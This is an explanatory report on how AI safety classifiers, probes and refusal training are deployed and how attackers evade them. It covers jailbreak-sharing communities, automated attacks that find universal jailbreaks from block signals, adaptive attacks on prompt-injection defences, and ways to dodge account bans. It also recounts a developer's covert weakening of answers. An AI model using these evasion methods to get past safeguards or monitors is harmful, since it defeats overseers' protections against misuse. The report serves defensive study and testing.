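# How Attackers Wear Down Widely Used AI Safety Filters and Refusal Training

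## What refusal training and safety classifiers do, and how they are deployed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from vast collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. This report mainly covers two safeguards. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines such requests. A safety classifier is a separate model or detector that screens prompts, answers or whole exchanges and blocks the harmful ones.

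Companies use refusal training and safety classifiers together because neither is reliable alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the weakness of current refusal training as the reason for building separate monitors. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and users sometimes trick them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

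### One request through a deployed system

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies differ in which of the following safeguards they use and in what order, but OpenAI and Anthropic both use most of them.

Before the model writes an answer, an input classifier scores how likely the user's prompt is to be harmful. Developers typically build this classifier by further training a small language model on labelled examples. Anthropic generates its examples by machine from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Some input classifiers score only the latest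 message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for these defences, recommends that filters also take in the conversation history, since a user can spread a harmful request over several turns.

Developers who deploy a classifier must also decide how the system acts on its score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input classifier that anyone can download, leaves this decision to the application, which may block the prompt, pass it to a larger model, send it to a human reviewer or ask the user to clarify. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, the system hands the request to a less capable model.

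If the ransomware request gets through, the model's own training may still lead it to refuse. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful and harmless requests and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make safe answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on real and synthetic conversations, on attacks built to defeat refusals, and in simulated computer environments where the model has to both act and answer safely. On severe biology prompts, Astra scored 0.998 for safety, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not refusing harmless biology prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

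While the model processes the prompt it computes activations: for every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

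A standard function then converts s into a value between 0 and 1, and the probe fires if that value exceeds a threshold. Training finds the weights that best separate labelled harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same screening.

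A short harmful passage hardly changes the average in a very long prompt, and the simple averaging probe missed 99.13% of attacks that the Google team had placed inside long stretches of code. A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result missed 3.03%.

OpenAI uses probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", in its higher-risk settings. When a probe flags content, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI then blocks the answer or lets it resume.

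An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, but it receives only the answer, and an answer in agreed code words can look innocent. An exchange classifier receives the prompt and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced Anthropic's earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which used about 50% more compute. It then reduced the compute with a two-stage arrangement, in which a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a second one that uses roughly three times as much compute. OpenAI's version also has two tiers. Fast classifiers determine whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts the flagged answers by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones.

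Account-level enforcement draws on the record of all a user's attempts, such as nine failures followed by a success on the tenth. OpenAI puts accounts that cross set risk thresholds through deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The company can then add monitoring, move the account to stricter settings, or suspend or ban it. Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. These measures can't take back an answer the user already has, but they make repeated attempts risky for anyone who wants to keep the account.

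### How quickly an operator can change each part

Thresholds and routing rules are the easiest to change because they are settings. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, keeps them in a configuration file outside the model so the operator can revise them without retraining.

Teaching a classifier to recognise something new requires fresh training data and testing, which has taken weeks in recent cases. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier against a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic's later overhaul of its biology classifier took "several weeks", during which staff rewrote the constitution, consulted experts, produced new data, and retrained and checked the classifier. Probes take little compute to train, but each works with only one model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI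 therefore trains and tunes a new set for every release.

Refusal training is the slowest safeguard to change. It shapes the same weights the model uses for everything else, so strengthening refusals in one area can disturb behaviour elsewhere, and the developer has to test the whole model again. OpenAI released its newest robustness training as part of a new model, Astra. It also trained Astra to follow a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can quickly switch on for particular accounts. This partly avoids the delay, but only for dangers the developer foresaw. For unforeseen dangers, an operator will usually turn to the classifiers first.

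### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should stop. *SoK*, a survey of external safeguards by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), counts an attack as a jailbreak only if the classifier returns "allow" and a judge finds that the model's response meets the attacker's harmful goal. A prompt therefore doesn't count if the classifier allows it but the model refuses, or if the classifier blocks it but the model would have answered. The survey separates the share of attacks that pass the classifier from the attack success rate, which counts only those that also draw a harmful answer. The first figure can be much higher than the second, so anyone comparing published results needs to know which one a company has reported.

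A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse and share it. Definitions differ on how many requests it must work on. Cunningham and colleagues require success on most of the test questions in one field, such as chemical and biological weapons, while Anthropic elsewhere describes a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, are usually less serious. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts against a particular defence. A static test, by contrast, replays a fixed list of known attacks.

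### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Classifiers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs a classifier lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. For a given classifier that blocks every input scoring above a threshold, changing the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. The table below shows how an invented classifier of this kind handles 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

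| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed (of 100) | Miss rate | Harmless prompts blocked (of 9,900) | False alarm rate | Harmful share of all blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2% | 495 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 99 | 1% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 30% | 10 | 0.1% | 88% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 blocks 28 more harmful prompts and 485 more harmless ones. The tradeoff is worse on a popular service, where far fewer than one in a hundred prompts are harmful. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, the middle setting would block 9 of them and about 100 harmless ones. At a hundred million prompts a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means roughly a million harmless prompts are blocked daily.

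An operator therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. At that threshold, their chosen probe blocked 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of the harmless security questions. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Because miss rates varied this much with the same classifier and threshold, a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were tested.

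Anthropic, by contrast, gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. At launch they blocked almost all biology requests. A minor jailbreak may then get answers only to the harmless requests inside the margin. The extra blocking was tolerable partly because blocked users still got an answer from a weaker model, and Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

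Retraining a classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving the threshold cannot do. After the August 2026 overhaul, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's tests. The company says the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful content, but its announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it misses more than the old one did. Two-stage systems ease the trade-off differently, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but the user never notices it. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

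### One safeguard for every user

A company that hosts a model normally runs it in identical deployment: every user of a product meets the same weights, the same filters and the same thresholds. This has a real advantage for the defender, since one repair protects everybody at once. But it also lets anyone with an account study the safeguard that protects everyone. An attacker can experiment in private, and a prompt that works on the attacker's account will probably work on a stranger's. (Only probably, because models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.)

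Ordinary users see little of how the defences work. Users of Fable 5 get a notice when a classifier blocks them, which amounts to a yes-or-no signal. OpenAI tells its hired testers which stage of the defence blocked an attempt, but keeps details that might help attackers out of its public documents. The defences stay fixed, but an outsider has to learn how they work by trial and error while account-level enforcement runs in the background.

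Safeguards vary somewhat between users. OpenAI applies Astra's stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk and loosens some restrictions for vetted security and biology researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and the less restricted Mythos 5 is reserved for approved organisations. These arrangements divide users into a few groups, but everyone within a group still faces the same safeguard. An attacker who opens a new account with no history is placed in the largest group, with the general public.

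### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes that the company keeps the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run a copy. There is no account to suspend, and the ransomware request passes through no classifier or probe unless the user chooses to install one. Only the refusal training remains, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that basic techniques remove it cheaply. If a weakness is discovered later, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change the copies that people already have.

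In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, experts broke the safeguards on open-weight models much faster than those on the best-defended hosted models. They broke the safeguards on some poorly defended hosted models about as quickly as those on open-weight models, so hosting makes strong safeguards possible but doesn't guarantee them. A business that runs an open-weight model for its customers can add its own classifiers, but these restrict only that business's customers. Some researchers are trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by removing harmful material from the training data. The Institute calls the evidence for this early, and it is still unclear how precisely the method can target harmful abilities.

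Open models also limit what a safeguard on a hosted model can achieve. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that a company blocks in its hosted model today may therefore soon appear in an open model without working safeguards. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading hosted models give governments and other defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer".

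## How attackers find and pass on ways around a shared safeguard

Attackers find most jailbreaks by trial and error. An attacker sends a request that the safeguards should stop, reads the response, changes something and tries again. A flat refusal gives the attacker little information, while a partial answer suggests that the last change helped. Once a version works, the attacker may try the same technique on other harmful requests to see whether it is universal. The attacker can then post the jailbreak, sell it or keep it private.

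After a jailbreak becomes public, people who copy it test it on their own requests, report failures and reword it when the company blocks the original. Some sites organised this feedback. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one of them, JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024 and let users upload jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked. Everyone faced much the same safeguard, so a newcomer could rely on the votes and start with the top entry instead of experimenting.

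### Public sharing in 2022 and 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Its success rates are out of date because they describe models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, but its record of who shared jailbreaks and how the jailbreaks spread is less dated.

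Of the 803 accounts that shared at least one jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. If those jailbreaks did not overlap, these 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the collection. The busiest account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

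Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 "communities", or families of similar texts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts circulated each of these small families over 42 days, while 24 accounts circulated each larger family over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and vary the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but a family with more members will tend to span more days by chance alone. The day counts also run from the first post to the last, and people can keep sharing a jailbreak long after it has stopped working.

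Most jailbreak families appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep it off public platforms, where the company might notice it. So a company that monitors only public sites will learn of some jailbreaks months late.

The study also found that jailbreaks from the main families succeeded on 68.5% of test questions against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% against the June version, but only 10.3% against the November version. The November model refused even simple arithmetic when the question was placed inside one of the old jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI's repair detected the jailbreak text regardless of the request inside it. Slightly altered copies could therefore get through, and they raised the best jailbreak's success rate,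 which had fallen to 47.7%, to as much as 85.7%.

### What later studies found

More recent evidence suggests individual jailbreaks now stop working much sooner. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, sampled 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for only "a week or a few days". Many users turned to open-weight models, where a known jailbreak keeps working, but they found those models slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are making it harder for beginners to use AI for crime at scale.

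Their evidence comes from forum posts, which may miss some working jailbreaks because people who have one have a reason to keep quiet about it. The "week or a few days" that users report is how long a method keeps working, so it isn't comparable to the 208 days in the earlier study, which measured how long people kept posting variants. A company could block each version within days and still face the same family of jailbreaks for most of a year.

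Sharing has also become more commercial. Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, found that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. The company's researcher also said that people promote jailbreaks on X, but called this more an interpretation than a finding from data. Some of the products are poor. Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot, who admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could do as well with a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak.

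Attackers can share fewer jailbreaks in public without sharing fewer overall. Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025), closing one of the places where Shen and colleagues had gathered their prompts. The security company Bitsight still found jailbreak activity on forums, in code repositories, on Telegram and in direct messages between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, adds that users were moving past fixed prompts that anyone could copy. The number of public posts has therefore become a less reliable guide to how many jailbreaks are in use.

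Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) see no escalating contest between attackers and defenders. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, they analysed a sample from 2.2 million conversations with chatbots, including some from hacking competitions. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats by measures such as vocabulary, predictability and compressibility, and they did not grow more complex over time. The chatbots' replies became less toxic in mid-2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues infer that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on jailbreaks and that defenders can keep up.

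Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak weakens the inference. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's words and the reply as toxic. This test would count an exchange of insults but miss a politely worded question about nerve agents. Averages over all users also reveal little about the few people who write jailbreaks for everyone else. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers or other advanced attackers might develop more sophisticated methods that ordinary users then copy.

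In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 new jailbreaks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Jailbreaks that relied on psychological manipulation worked significantly better than technical tricks. This fits with most sharers being amateurs, since anyone who can write a persuasive message can modify this kind of jailbreak.

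### What sharing saves

A rough calculation shows why attacks on a shared safeguard tend to be shared. Suppose a skilled attacker needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, an hour of this work is worth $200, and 10,000 people want the result. These figures are illustrative, though seven hours is close to what Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* for one model that the UK AI Security Institute tested.

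| Illustrative case | Total cost | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker searches and keeps the result | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| 10,000 people use the result, and copying is free | $1,400 | $0.14 |
| 10,000 people use it, and each spends 15 minutes finding and testing a copy | $501,400 | $50.14 |
| The company blocks it every week for a year, and copying is free | $72,800 | $7.28 |
| 10,000 people each face a different safeguard and search alone | $14,000,000 | $1,400 |

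If finding a jailbreak takes effort S, copying it takes effort c, and N people want it, the group's total effort is S + Nc when it shares and N × S when everyone searches alone. In a large group that shares, copying makes up nearly all of the total. Frequent repairs therefore hurt attackers both by forcing a new search and by filling the forums with jailbreaks that no longer work, which each user has to sort through. The second effect may well be larger, and it matches the complaints that Hughes and colleagues found.

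Nobody would spend the $14 million. Most people who use a copied jailbreak could not find one themselves in seven hours, or would not bother, so separate safeguards would mainly make them give up. The figure also assumes that a jailbreak for one safeguard is useless against the others. The more jailbreaks transfer, the closer the total gets to $1,400.

Davies reports that his team broke an earlier model in about ten minutes because they already knew of a public attack that worked. At the same illustrative rate, that labour would cost about $33.

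### Automated attackers

Software can now do much of the searching, and it needs very little feedback. The UK AI Security Institute built a program that finds universal jailbreaks for classifiers when all it receives after each attempt is whether the system blocked the input. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives the results against two of the strongest systems in public use:

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on harmful biology questions |
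|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with some basic extra prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% |

The scores depend on how many specific technical details the answers contained, and the program had not used the test questions in its search. Before the attack, the average score against Anthropic's system was zero. Human testers had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours on that system and found one fully successful jailbreak.

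The $330 pays for one run of a finished program. The Institute needed months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. If that meant six 40-hour weeks at $200 an hour, the labour would cost $48,000. The program also attacks only the classifier, so the testers had to add a jailbreak, found by a person, to get past the model's own refusals. They describe that as much the easier part. Automation thus moves most of the expense from each search to building the tool. Whoever has the tool can run it again after a company repairs its safeguard, which is why the Institute warns against treating the attack as a single flaw that a company can patch.

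Account-level enforcement is a bigger obstacle than the computing bill. The Institute used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Without that protection, if half of the 660,000 queries triggered a block and the company closed any account after 100 blocks, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, along with requests for help evading bans, but thousands of accounts cost money and leave a pattern that a company can look for. Because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect the search, the Institute recommends monitoring across many interactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against this attack.

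An attacker also needs the answers that get past the classifier to be good. Some jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that the model does worse at the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested a range of jailbreaks on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The heaviest disguises got 52–92% of exchanges past Anthropic's latest classifier but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The Institute's automated attack got 92–100% past it and reduced ability by less than 5%. Twenty-five prompts is a small set, but the gap is wide and appeared on all three models. Defenders can therefore no longer count on jailbreaks that beat a strong classifier to make the model's answers worse.

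Other automated attackers are ordinary language models that hold a conversation with the target and adjust as they go. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), by Hagendorff and colleagues, tested four models in this role, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports their overall success rate as 97.14%. A single overall rate can hide large differences between targets, so it is a poor estimate for any particular product. More importantly, the attackers were general-purpose models that worked with little or no human help. The survey also describes specially trained attackers with only a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, that succeeded against much larger models. With tools like these, people who could not write a jailbreak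 themselves can have one generated for their purpose, so they depend less on jailbreaks that others have shared.

### Hiding the response from attackers

Human and automated attackers both need to know when an attempt has failed. A company could try to hide this from them, as Anthropic briefly did with one safeguard. At its release, Fable 5 visibly handed flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. For requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which the company explains that it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

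In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. One policy expert called it "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

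The company's developer account then explained its reasoning in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and making them robust takes time. Invisible ones can be narrower, it said, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It chose invisible safeguards for that reason, "and that was the wrong tradeoff".

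A safeguard can be narrower when attackers cannot easily find its boundary. If they can find the exact point where blocking begins, they can stay just on the permitted side of it, so the operator needs a wide safety margin, like the one around Fable 5's other classifiers. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, sets out the security case for silent safeguards in more detail. Automated methods such as the Institute's need a clear signal after every attempt. A block provides one, but an answer that is slightly worse than it might have been is much harder for a program to score. The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic did not use silent safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous, if they work so well.

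Its main objection is that silence also takes information away from the defender. Users can complain about false alarms only if they see a notice, and according to the essay, such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. Without notices, outsiders also would not know if the company later widened the safeguard. Researchers whose work lies near the boundary cannot trust any answer, even a good one, and several safety researchers told the essay's author that they were hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. One reader who commented after the reversal had been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader wrote that the work was good enough that only the notice had revealed the switch.

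Readers of the essay also disagreed about whether silently weakening answers would fool a capable attacker. One expected a well-resourced group to study the weakened answers for a few hours and then treat them like refusals. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full-strength work could tell the difference. Much depends on how easily the attacker can check an answer. Someone who asks for ransomware can run the code and see whether it locks files, but a subtle error in a laboratory procedure might take weeks of work to discover. Anthropic withdrew the safeguard too soon for anyone to measure how much it slowed attackers.

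On the evidence so far, the case against silent safeguards is stronger than the case for them when a product has many legitimate users near the boundary. False alarms and loss of trust are certain, while silence helps only if attackers can't test what they receive. But visible notices also give attackers information. Under the revised policy, software developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a reason with each refusal, and so do attackers with the same kind of account.

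## Testing a safeguard against attackers who adapt to it

A static test takes the fewest resources, but it covers only known jailbreaks, and attackers can change their methods once they learn which safeguard they face. In an adaptive test, the tester designs attacks for that specific safeguard.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

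### A test procedure

A sound test of a safeguard has seven steps.

1. State the claim. "This model resists jailbreaks" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the harmful requests, the standard for success and the false alarm rate the operator will accept. For example: no single jailbreak gets detailed answers to more than five of these eight questions, and the classifier blocks at most 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Without the second half, a classifier that blocked everything would pass.

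2. Fix what the attacker knows and can spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who receive only its output scores, and attackers who receive only its text. The tester also needs to set the number of attempts, the hours and the computing budget, and decide whether the operator will ban accounts during the test. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a defence works.

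3. Run a static test. If old jailbreaks still work, the developer should repair the safeguard before paying for anything more expensive. The success rate is a floor, because an attacker who can invent new methods can also use the old ones.

4. Run automated attacks that target this safeguard. An off-the-shelf attack program usually tries only to make the model answer, so the tester has to give it the further goal of getting past the classifier. The tester should then raise the budget until the success rate stops climbing.

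5. Bring in people, tell them how the safeguard works and pay them for results.

6. Read the apparent successes, along with a sample of the failures. Automated judges make mistakes in both directions.

7. Report the effort next to the result. "No universal jailbreak found" could describe a weekend's work or a year's, and a reader can interpret it only with the hours, attempts, access and rewards.

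### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four families of attack. Three are automated and share a basic loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the promising ones and trying again.

Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the input would help the attack succeed. They need full access to the model, and the researchers found them unreliable because a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for high scores. Search attacks keep a pool of candidates and have a language model rewrite the best ones over many generations. The fourth family is human attack, which the researchers tested in an online competition with more than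 500 participants.

Many of the 12 defences address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. The attacker's aim differs from a jailbreaker's, but the testing problem is the same.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; 96–98% for RPO |
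| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Relies on a check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every trial; 76–95% for MELON |

Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time on a standard set of tasks, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition, where training a model on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect it from new ones.

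Testing MELON only against attackers who didn't know its design would have made it look somewhat more effective than it is. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task and compares its actions in the two runs. A search attack without this information succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacker the design, it found a way to behave differently in each run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

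On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. This compares one program with the combined efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program. But the combined result is more useful for judging a safeguard that millions of people share, because once one person finds an attack that works, the others can use it too.

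These experiments provide less evidence about the strongest commercial safeguards. Three of the four filters were small language models, much weaker than the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI now use. The researchers tested each defence on the tasks its developers had chosen, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. The researchers describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up much of what an operator faces.

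### What attackers learn between attempts

Even newly written attacks can make a safeguard look stronger than it is if the tester allows only one try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set language models to attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model had to keep a password secret, and in another it had to ignore a forged change to a reviewer's score. The attacker had up to 15 attempts. Each attempt started a new session, so the defender had no memory of earlier ones, while the attacker kept a record of all its attempts and the replies.

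Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

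Fifteen attempts also give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck. To separate luck from learning, Jain and colleagues reran three scenarios with an attacker that had no record of its earlier attempts. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker with the record won 13 of 36 under the same limit of 15 attempts. Nearly all of the gain in these scenarios therefore came from learning.

In a separate experiment, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests against a defender that started afresh each time and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. Testers should treat the higher figure as more realistic because chatbot users can usually discard the conversation by opening a new one, although account-level enforcement restores some of the operator's memory.

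The averages also hid large differences between types of request. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results, but in a larger follow-up Opus gave up the password in 30 of 60 contests, against 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. With the forged score, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would miss the weakness an attacker would exploit, so testers should report results separately for each type of request.

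These scenarios test whether an outsider can mislead a model while it does a task, which is slightly different from testing whether a user can persuade it to help with a weapon. The attackers were commercial models that sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a determined person might do better.

### Developers attacking their own defence

The developers of a new defence are well placed to attack it because they know it best, but they have little incentive to publish a bad result. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked their own filter, LADE, in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*.

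Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first. Harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns of probabilities, even among tokens the model is unlikely to choose. LADE takes the 500 tokens that best separate the two kinds of request and turns their probabilities into a list, x. It then measures the average distance from x to the five most similar lists, r₁ to r₅, in a stored collection from known harmful requests:

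d = (‖x − r₁‖ + ‖x − r₂‖ + … + ‖x − r₅‖) / 5

If d is at or below a threshold, the request resembles the harmful ones and LADE blocks it.

Lee and colleagues first tested LADE against GCG, a standard gradient-based attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model start a harmful answer. LADE flagged all 50 attack prompts. They then used complete knowledge of LADE to adapt the attack to also push d above the threshold, and LADE flagged only 48% of the prompts. When they adapted the attack to four other filters in the same way, WildGuard flagged 22% of the prompts and the other three flagged 2% or none.

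Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE held up better because it uses the probabilities of the model under attack. The attacker has to change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. With a separate filter, an attacker can work more independently on evading the filter and getting the harmful answer.

The 0.48 figure probably overstates how well LADE withstands adaptive attacks. The attack ran for 200 steps and tried 128 candidates at each, or 25,600 candidates per prompt. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG normally uses 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, which is ten times as many candidates in total. LADE also did worse in a follow-up by Lee and colleagues, who added examples of successful evasions to its stored collection and then aimed a new attack at the improved version. The improved version's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.48, and the original LADE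 scored only 0.24 against this stronger attack.

The repair raised detection of one family of jailbreaks from 42% to 93.5%, but it also more than doubled the false alarm rate, from 2.2% to 5.4%.

### One safeguard through several rounds

Anthropic has published several rounds of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, which show how attackers and developers responded to each other. The first design had separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. To train them, Anthropic used a model without refusal training to write requests and answers for each forbidden and allowed category in the constitution. It then added more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The output classifier scored the answer at every token, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

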